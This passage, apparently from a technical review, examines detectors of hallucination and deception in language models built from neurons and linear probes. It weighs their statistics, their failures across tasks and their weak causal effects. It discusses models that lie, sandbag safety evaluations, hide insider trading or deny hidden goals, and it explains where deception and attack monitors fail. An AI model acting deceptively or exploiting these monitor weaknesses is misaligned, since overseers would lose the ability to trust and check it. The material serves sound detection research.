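$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\sum_j |\theta_j|,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier uses a neuron only if doing so reduces the prediction error by more than the weight costs.

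The calculation is easiest for a classifier that minimises squared error, with inputs that are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. If a neuron has a positive correlation $c$ with the target, its weight is $c-\lambda$, or exactly 0 if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a correlation of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.3, and a correlation of 0.1 gives a weight of 0. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, shrinks all the weights but rarely makes one exactly 0.

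Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. They make up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, depending on the model. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each have 459,000 feed-forward neurons, but Mistral-7B has about 160 H-neurons and Llama-3.1-8B has only about 9.

### Selected neurons against random ones

For comparison, the team trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They tested both kinds of classifier on equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The tests included new TriviaQA questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name.

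| Model | TriviaQA, random neurons | TriviaQA, selected neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
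| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

The selected neurons also did better on two other question sets, one of them biomedical. Across all four sets and six models, they did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where they did worse than guessing. The neurons may still have contained useful information there, since a threshold learned on TriviaQA could be wrong for other questions.

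High accuracy on questions about invented things is also less impressive than it looks. Any substantive answer to such a question is false, so a truthful response has to decline or question the premise, which a monitor could often recognise from the text alone. This may explain why random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 80.9% accuracy.

Even Llama-3.1-8B's detector adds up the weighted scores of about nine neurons, so it monitors a small population. Its success doesn't show that monitoring any one of those neurons alone would work. The results for the random neurons also suggest that information about hallucination is spread across more neurons than the few selected.

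### The same detector with different neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. The paper used TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (questions people had typed into a search engine). Detection replicated with only two to nine neurons. On Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.97 for BioASQ and 0.63 for NQ-Open.

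They labelled refusals as wrong answers, whereas Gao and colleagues had excluded them. Their detector may therefore be partly detecting refusals, which are not hallucinations.

They then checked whether the selected neurons were unique. The table shows the results for Gemma. For TriviaQA, it uses a second run that selected ten neurons.

| Question set | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Share also chosen with an L2 penalty |
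|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier left out. A correlation of 0.7 means that one neuron accounts for about half of the other's variance, so the neurons left out may not be perfect substitutes.

For the resampling test, Cavus and colleagues drew new training sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and selected neurons again with each. They measured the overlap between selections by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. For two selections of ten neurons, a value of 0.47 means they share about six. Two random selections from Gemma's 348,160 neurons would almost never share any. The selection therefore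 changes considerably with the sample, but it isn't random.

### Why L1 chooses arbitrarily among correlated neurons

Suppose two neurons always have identical activations. The classifier makes the same predictions whether it puts a weight of 0.3 on either one or 0.15 on both. The absolute weights add up to 0.3 each time, so the L1 penalty is also the same and the objective favours none of these choices. An L2 penalty would favour the even split.

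When the neurons are only similar, small differences decide which one the classifier chooses. In the squared-error version with a penalty of 0.2, suppose neuron A has a correlation of 0.50 with hallucination, neuron B has 0.48, and the two have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Neuron A gets a weight of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. What remains for B to explain is

$$0.48 - 0.95\times 0.30 = 0.195,$$

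which is below the penalty, so B gets a weight of 0. In a new sample, the correlations might be 0.48 for A and 0.50 for B, and the classifier would choose B and drop A. An L2 penalty of the same strength would give A and B weights of 0.27 and 0.19 in the first sample and simply swap them in the second.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove a version of this for the lasso (least-squares regression with an L1 penalty). In their example, two variables measure the same hidden quantity, each with a little independent noise, and a third variable contains a separate, weaker signal. As the amount of data grows, the lasso almost always picks one of the two measurements first, each with equal probability, and then picks the third variable before the other measurement. This order is sensible for prediction because the other measurement adds little new information, but it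 means that being left out is weak evidence that a variable is uninformative.

Low overlap between selections in the resampling test may be less discouraging than it seems, because it can occur even when the underlying signal is perfectly stable. If ten neurons carry the same signal, each may appear in only a tenth of the selections even though every selection includes one of them. Faletto and Bien simulated ten such variables, each with a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden quantity. Resampling ranked them below many weaker variables because the selections were divided among the ten.

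A selected neuron may even be irrelevant. According to *A Stable Lasso* (2025), the lasso may fail to distinguish an irrelevant variable from relevant ones that are highly correlated with it. One alternative is the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) shows that this method tends to keep or drop strongly correlated variables together. It would select more neurons, but give a better idea of how many carry the signal.

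The number of selected neurons also depends on the method. Zou notes in a talk on the elastic net that when there are more variables than training examples, the lasso can't select more variables than examples. A stronger penalty reduces the number further. A detector that uses nine neurons therefore shows that nine are enough for a certain level of accuracy, but it gives little evidence of how many other neurons could have been used instead.

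### Random sets of a few hundred neurons

If many neurons carry the signal, a large enough random set should include some of them. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical questions with three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how well each one alone separated right answers from wrong ones, then trained a linear classifier on the top $k$. They compared it with classifiers trained on $k$ random neurons from the same layer.

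The selected neurons outperformed random sets mainly when $k$ was below about 50, and random sets caught up by about 300 neurons. Performance peaked at around 300 to 750 neurons and then declined, so the whole layer did worse than a random subset of that size. With 500 random neurons, the AUROC was within 0.007 of the best classifier's on every model.

However, the test combined four sets of questions with very different error rates. Meditron, one of the medical models, got 74% of questions wrong on one set and 5% on another. A classifier could therefore score well just by recognising which set a question came from. The published error counts are enough to calculate the AUROC of a detector that scores each question only by which set it came from.

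| Model | Question set only | Whole layer | 500 random neurons | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.769 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.796 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.863 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, predicting hallucination from the question set alone gives almost the same AUROC as the best classifier. Their random neurons may mostly reflect the format or subject of the question. Classifiers trained and tested only on MedQA, the largest set, reached just 0.58 for Meditron and 0.59 for PMC-LLaMA. Llama-3.1-8B's result is much better evidence of a real signal, since its classifiers reached 0.79 to 0.97 on the four sets separately.

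Even the Llama detector would raise many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 90% of the wrong answers, only 41% of the answers it flags are wrong. Because the model got 21% of the questions wrong, the detector would flag about 45% of all its answers.

Vankadaru and colleagues also trained their medical classifiers with an L1 penalty. These classifiers kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons from a single layer, whereas Gao and colleagues' method selected 9 to 160 from entire models of similar size. The medical classifiers used about 21,000 training examples, while Gao and colleagues used 2,000 responses, and the two teams chose the penalty strength differently. The difference in neuron counts supports the view that the number selected depends heavily on the procedure.

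The ranking of neurons also depended on the choice of score. Replacing the contribution score with the plain activation usually changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003, but the two versions had only one to four of their top 50 neurons in common.

### Sixteen neurons before the answer begins

*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) avoids the problem of mixed question sets by testing each set separately. Its detector reads neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. An operator could therefore stop a doubtful answer before the user sees it, and wouldn't need a second model to find the answer words.

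To choose neurons, they used 8,000 examples from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. They gave each neuron a score of

$$|\text{average when wrong} - \text{average when right}| \times \lVert w_j\rVert,$$

where the averages are of the neuron's activation minus one of the inputs that produced it. They then trained new classifiers on TriviaQA, using only the neurons chosen on CounterFact.

On CounterFact itself, they compared linear classifiers that each used about 4,000 inputs from one of three models.

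| Inputs to the classifier | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Residual stream after the last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The random neurons did slightly better than the selected ones, but the lowest-ranked neurons were almost useless. The signal is therefore widespread but uneven. In a hypervector, by contrast, any 4,000 components would do equally well. A random set works here because it includes enough of the informative neurons.

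The scoring method may explain why the selected neurons did worse. The score measures the difference between two averages but doesn't account for how noisy the neuron is. If their output weights have the same length, a neuron that shifts by 2 with a standard deviation of 20 ranks above one that shifts by 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Assuming Gaussian noise, the first neuron alone has an AUROC of 0.53 and the second 0.76. Many of the top-ranked neurons may also carry the same information.

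On TriviaQA, Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons with random neurons from the same layers. The selected neurons beat the random average for every model and set size, and their advantage was much larger in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, selection helped for Mistral in sets of up to 64 neurons and for Llama in sets of up to 128, but never for Qwen.

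On TriviaQA, a linear classifier using only 16 selected neurons beat one trained on the last layer's residual stream. The residual-stream classifiers used thousands of inputs and scored 0.76 for Mistral, 0.72 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. This is a fairly weak comparison, because a small neural network trained on the same residual stream reached 0.82 to 0.84, and the last layer is not necessarily the best one to use.

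A much simpler monitor, which used the lowest logit among the tokens of the finished answer, was also competitive on two of the models. Its AUROC was 0.75 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama, compared with 0.74 and 0.77 for the linear classifier on about 4,000 selected neurons. On Mistral, the classifier did far better, at 0.80 against 0.63. For some models, the main advantage of monitoring neurons may be that the warning comes before the answer.

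### How the curves compare with the levelling-off formula

The formula for combining equally informative units with correlated noise predicts that AUROC rises quickly as units are added, then levels off. The rising part of the random-neuron curves fits this prediction well. For illustration, if a hallucination shifted every neuron by 0.2 standard deviations and every pair had a noise correlation of 0.028, the AUROC would be 0.56 for one neuron, 0.77 for 100 and 0.79 for 300, with a ceiling of 0.80.

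Selected neurons depart from the formula because they are more informative than average, so their curve starts higher and has less room to rise. On TriviaQA, the curve peaked at 512 neurons for Mistral and 256 for Qwen and Llama, out of about 4,000 in the full set.

The decline in the medical curves departs further from the formula, which allows for a plateau but not a fall. The formula assumes a plain sum, whereas a classifier has to learn a weight for every neuron from limited data. Each weight is slightly wrong, and once extra neurons add little information, these errors can outweigh the benefit. A classifier for a whole layer of BioMistral learns 14,336 weights, one per neuron, from about 21,000 examples. With unlimited data and suitable training, adding neurons should never make the best weighted sum worse.

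### How much one neuron reveals

Exact results for single neurons are scarce. The smallest detector with a stated AUROC in these studies used two MedGemma neurons and scored 0.61 on NQ-Open. At its chosen threshold, its accuracy was 53% with right and wrong answers weighted equally, barely better than guessing.

Vankadaru and colleagues report that the best single neuron's average activation differed between right and wrong answers by 0.92 to 1.28 standard deviations across the four models. If the activations followed bell curves, this would give an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.82. But the upper figure, for Meditron, is higher than the 0.80 of the best classifier, which could use many neurons. The bell-curve estimate is therefore probably too high, and the mixed question sets inflate it further.

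An operator also can't assume that the same neuron stays useful throughout a response. When the medical team ranked neurons at the end of the prompt and again at the first generated token, the two lists shared at most about three of their top 50 neurons. The overall pattern of activity across the top 500 neurons remained similar, scoring 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 means identical. An alarm on one neuron would therefore have to specify the token too, while a monitor that reads the whole population might be less affected by the change.

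### Detectors on unfamiliar subjects

A detector trained on general knowledge is much more useful if it also works on law or medicine. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained each classifier on one of six kinds of task and tested it on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task a classifier was trained on, but only 0.563 on the others.

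Detectors transferred best between science and law, with an average AUROC of 0.72 from science to law and 0.70 from law to science. Some other transfers were worse than chance. In one model, a detector trained to recognise errors about security flaws in code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements. Reversing its output would have given 0.79, but an operator would need labelled moral judgements to know to reverse it.

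Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons. But several of their tasks ask the model to choose between fixed options, so their detectors may mainly read which answer the model chose. If a model wrongly says "yes" in one task and wrongly says "no" in another, such a detector trained on the first task would fail on the second, or even flag the correct answers instead. Some of the errors, such as misclassifying the tone of a financial sentence, are not what most people mean by hallucinations. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.

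Detectors transferred much better between the three sets of factual questions that Cavus and colleagues used. The one trained on TriviaQA scored 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open. The one trained on NQ-Open scored 0.81 on BioASQ, even though the neurons selected for NQ-Open and BioASQ did not overlap. This is good evidence that different neurons can carry much the same signal.

The detector trained on BioASQ scored 0.97 on that dataset but only 0.63 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on NQ-Open, so it may have learned something specific to biomedical questions or their format. At its original threshold, its accuracy on both of the other datasets was about 50%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. The neurons still ranked answers slightly better than chance, but the detector was useless on those datasets without a new threshold.

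Together, these studies suggest that an operator can reuse a detector on similar questions after checking its threshold, but should not rely on it for a new type of task. Fitting separate detectors to different tasks would help only if the operator could tell which task a prompt belonged to.

### Detection without control

If certain neurons cause hallucinations, suppressing them should make a model more truthful. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted false premises, followed misleading text, abandoned correct answers when challenged and obeyed harmful instructions. All four generally became more common as the factor increased, though not steadily in every model. The researchers conclude that these neurons encode a tendency to comply with the user at the expense of truth or safety.

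Gao and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to H-neurons. The four tests also don't measure how often a model invents an answer to an ordinary question. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

Cavus and colleagues did include random neurons, and measured accuracy on 500 questions per condition.

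| | Gemma on TriviaQA | MedGemma on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to 0 | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

They interpret this as evidence that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.4, a difference of five questions in 500. Their significance test compared the suppressed model with the unchanged one, not the selected neurons with the random ones. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the selected ones, but in the opposite direction.

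Suppressing these neurons also made the models less accurate, the opposite of what one would expect if the neurons caused false answers. This may be partly because the selection included neurons that predict correct answers as well as wrong ones. But doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, so the experiment may mostly show that disturbing a model does some harm.

Two other studies found no reliable effect. Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to 0 in three models, which changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance. Tripling the activations had a similarly small effect.

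Vankadaru and colleagues tried three ways of steering the medical models. They altered the neurons with the highest contribution scores, shifted activations along the direction of greatest variation, and shifted them along the line between the average activations for right and wrong answers. None of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant benefit over the controls. Altering the selected neurons changed the output by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and stronger steering didn't help. They altered only one layer at a time, and some question sets had fewer than 50 wrong answers to test on, so they may have missed a small effect, and a more elaborate method could still work.

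A neuron can predict a hallucination without causing it. For example, a neuron that responds to obscure names might predict hallucinations well because models store fewer facts about obscure people, but silencing it would not supply the missing facts. Redundancy and self-repair may also reduce the effect of silencing a few neurons.

A neuron can still be useful as a detector when these interventions fail, but if it doesn't cause hallucinations, it predicts them reliably only as long as its activity continues to coincide with them. The neuron for obscure names would raise a false alarm whenever the model described an obscure person accurately, and would miss every false statement about a famous one.

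## Linear probes for deception

A model that lies has the right answer but gives a false one, whereas a model that hallucinates may lack the right answer. No single unit is known to mark lying, so detectors combine thousands of units, usually with a linear probe, the kind of weighted sum used in earlier sections to detect hallucination. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) defines lying as asserting something the model believes to be false, where its beliefs are whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition comes from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four language models.

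### Building a probe

A developer starts with examples of lies and honest answers, each with a label. The model processes each example, and the developer records the residual stream at one layer, often near the middle. Averaging it over the tokens of the answer leaves one vector $h$ of several thousand numbers. The probe then computes

$$\text{score} = w\cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ contains one weight per number and $b$ is a constant.

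The simplest method for choosing the weights, difference of means, sets $w$ to the average vector for lies minus the average vector for honest answers. Logistic regression instead converts the score into a probability of lying and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

The developer needs only ordinary traffic to set the threshold. Liars' Bench sets it so that a probe flags 1% of answers to everyday instructions. With 10,000 such answers, the threshold is just below the 100th highest score. Running the probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced the activations.

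In this invented example, two units respond mainly to something unrelated to lying, such as the length of the answer.

| | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest answers | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Four lies | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

An alarm that triggers on high values of unit A has an AUROC of 0.625, because the lie has the higher value in 10 of the 16 pairs of a lie and an honest answer. An alarm on low values of unit B has the same AUROC. The sum of the two units can't distinguish the classes, because it takes the values 3, 7, 11 and 15 for both, but subtracting B from A separates them perfectly. Lies average 5 on A and 4 on B, while honest answers average 4 and 5, so the difference between the class means gives the weights for this subtraction, 1 for A and −1 for B.

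Suppose unit A is 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four honest answers and 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four lies, while unit B is 1, 3, 5 and 7 on both. A difference-of-means probe gives B a weight of 0, so it uses only unit A and has an AUROC of 0.625. Logistic regression gives B a negative weight, because subtracting B removes the variation that the two units share. A − B is 0 for every honest answer and 1 for every lie, so this probe separates them perfectly, even though unit B alone can't distinguish them.

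The same flexibility makes logistic regression riskier. With few examples, it may separate the two groups using accidental differences, and the probe then fails on new data.

### The 2025 instruction-pair probe

Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., February 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers trained their probe. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases, so that only the instruction differed. They also discarded the last five tokens of each reply, which left fragments such as "The blue whale is the" that don't show whether the full statement is true.

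The tests were much more realistic than the training data. In some, the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets like these.

The result at a fixed threshold is less secure. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) write that the original paper reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. When they repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share caught to 73.2%. This correction doesn't affect the AUROC figures, which don't depend on a fixed threshold.

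The probe also flagged some completely honest responses. In follow-up work, Parrack and co-workers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so the probes may partly distinguish factual writing from invention.

### Other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game whose prompt included an explicit instruction to lie, but only 0.374, worse than chance, on a set of questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it could otherwise state correctly.

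In one example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have detected that the model was departing from its role. Another probe, trained with instructions about outright lies, classified the answer correctly.

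The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer explained 2.7% and the choice of training facts 2.5%. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues chose them using the test results, which an operator wouldn't have. A single general probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721. When Natarajan and colleagues generated new datasets for 16 known types of deception, the matching specialised probe beat the general probe on 12. Specialised probes can therefore help if the operator knows what type of deception to expect.

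The activations usually contain enough information to do better. Probes trained on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine of ten cases, though they may have relied on quirks of that dataset.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained on sandbagging examples scored 0.869 using only the first 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most. These components therefore contained the information needed to detect sandbagging, but the role-play probe had put its weight on the wrong directions.

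A language model described each component from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, then rated how well each description would apply to other situations. The ratings provided a way to look for better directions without using the test data. Restricting a role-play probe to the 19 best-rated components raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

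A method that works on one model can also fail on another. Al Zami and colleagues averaged a model's activations while it played various deceptive characters, did the same for honest characters, and used the difference as a probe. On Llama-3.3-70B, this scored an average of 0.899 across five datasets, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained on instruction pairs. On Qwen2.5-72B it scored 0.441. Getting Qwen to stay in character more often didn't fix the low score.

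### Probes that learn a correlate

A probe trained to detect lying may instead detect something that accompanies lies in its training data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may only have learned to recognise the prompt.

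More varied training data can fix such problems when developers know what to vary. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes trained in the standard way failed when the writing style changed. Training on several styles raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles absent from the training data.

Al Zami and colleagues examined a harder case from Liars' Bench, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. Llama-3.3-70B produced 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every reply that denies knowledge catches 125 of the lies and wrongly flags 135 of the honest answers, for an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. A probe trained on instruction pairs scored only slightly higher, at 0.936.

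At the benchmark's threshold, that probe caught none of the 139 lies. The lies scored higher than honest answers to the same kind of question, which is the comparison the AUROC measures. But the threshold comes from ordinary traffic, and none of the lies scored as high as the top 1% of that traffic. Setting thresholds on each dataset's own honest answers helped only partly. At a 1% false-alarm rate, none of the six detectors tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies, averaged over a model's datasets.

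To remove the effect of wording, they compared only replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. They also scored the same replies with 1,000 random sets of weights, and 2.5% of these sets had an AUROC above 0.733. Random weights can do this well because the lies and the honest replies answered different questions, so their activations also differed by subject. The probe seems to detect a real difference between lies and honest replies, but the difference in subject inflates its AUROC.

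They also built a probe specifically for this kind of lie. They compared questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, such as those about unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denial after each.

| Model | AUROC on identical denials | Level exceeded by 2.5% of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
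| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The evidence is good for Mistral, reasonable for Llama and weak for Qwen. The Gemma test had only 34 lies, too few to draw a conclusion.

### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also score well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe learns to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, the experimenter gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains a second probe on these labels. Grammar can't help the second probe, so it has to memorise each word's label. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. If the two score 95% and 90%, the selectivity is only 5 points, which suggests that grammar contributes little to the first probe's accuracy.

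*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for giving a word such as "love" one fixed label, although it can be a noun or a verb. This may make the task trivial and unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method with 74.48% accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels measures only the probe's own ability to learn.

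A deception probe could pass a control task with random labels and still not detect lying, because it might recognise *Rift*'s fiction-game prompt without memorising individual examples.

A more specific control can test whether a probe relies on a suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning can restore a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position. A probe that relied only on position would do equally well on the shuffled labels, but average AUROC was higher with the real labels, by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

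As a control, a deception study could train a second probe on labels shuffled among examples that share a prompt template. In *Rift*'s data, shuffling would leave the labels unchanged, because every example with the fiction-game template is a lie. The control probe would then match the real one, showing that the data can't separate lying from the template.

### Scarce examples of real deception

All these tests depend on correct labels, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that good labels are the main bottleneck. They are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They compare less strategic cases to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining gets it outside, without having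 any idea what its owner believes. You could test this by watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical.

A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may just be responding to the name. A model told to play a dishonest character may be following instructions without aiming to mislead anyone. Some prompts seem to change what the model believes, which would make its false statements sincere.

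Researchers can avoid part of the problem by studying statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but they still have to establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most existing models trained to lie believe what they deny, so they trained 13 new models that reveal their beliefs in their written reasoning. One of these models writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine endings when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

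Cooney and colleagues point out that this kind of check is itself a form of lie detection. It limits the tests to models whose lies at least one method can already detect.

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on models trained to lie and on models prompted to lie. Two were activation probes, one used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and one was a language model that read the model's reasoning. On prompted lies from 31 models, all four tended to do better on more capable models. The median balanced accuracy of the first three fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the trained liars, where 0.50 is chance. The language model scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because they had been chosen for having readable reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs but might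 still contribute to a wider audit.

### Larger probes and more training data

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results by training larger probes on 163,016 transcripts. In most of these, the evidence of a lie is in the conversation itself, for example when a tool returns one result and the model reports another, so the same labels can be used for many models.

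The examples are designed to prevent shortcuts. A typical one contains a true or false answer, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply of yes or no. "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, so neither the first answer nor the reply alone reveals the label. This resembles the earlier pair of units, which identified cats only when the two disagreed. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the answer's truth and the reply in its activations.

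Their largest probe is a small transformer rather than a linear probe, and it combines activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested it on AI agents doing computer tasks. Some of the agents had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The strongest language models that monitored only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976.

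They also returned to hidden goals, where Cooney and colleagues' probes had done badly. One model falsely denied having a particular goal, and another truthfully denied having it. With the reasoning removed, the largest probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, and it caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false-alarm rate. Because the test used only two models, any difference between them that affected the probe's score could have produced this result. A more convincing test compared transcripts containing a model's real hidden goal with transcripts containing other goals, and the AUROC was as high as 0.997.

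These results suggest that the earlier probes failed because of their training or design, not because the activations lacked the information. They don't show that a probe would detect spontaneous deception, because the agents were following instructions to do the secret tasks and most of the training data is artificial.

Probes also have strong competition from active methods, such as having the suspect model judge its own transcript. The top entries in a contest that scored lie detectors on ten datasets held back for testing used active methods. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that a simple instruction-pair probe would have come fifth out of 30 on the eight datasets they could test, with an average AUROC of 0.784.

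### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes don't look for deception by the model, but they show what happens when a probe runs on real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a serious problem with long prompts.

| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
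|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The ordinary linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. If a harmful request takes up 1,000 of 900,000 tokens, averaging dilutes its effect 900-fold. Using the highest moving average solves this, but a long prompt offers far more chances for a high score by accident. Range checks on hundreds of units also created many chances for false alarms.

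The selected probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

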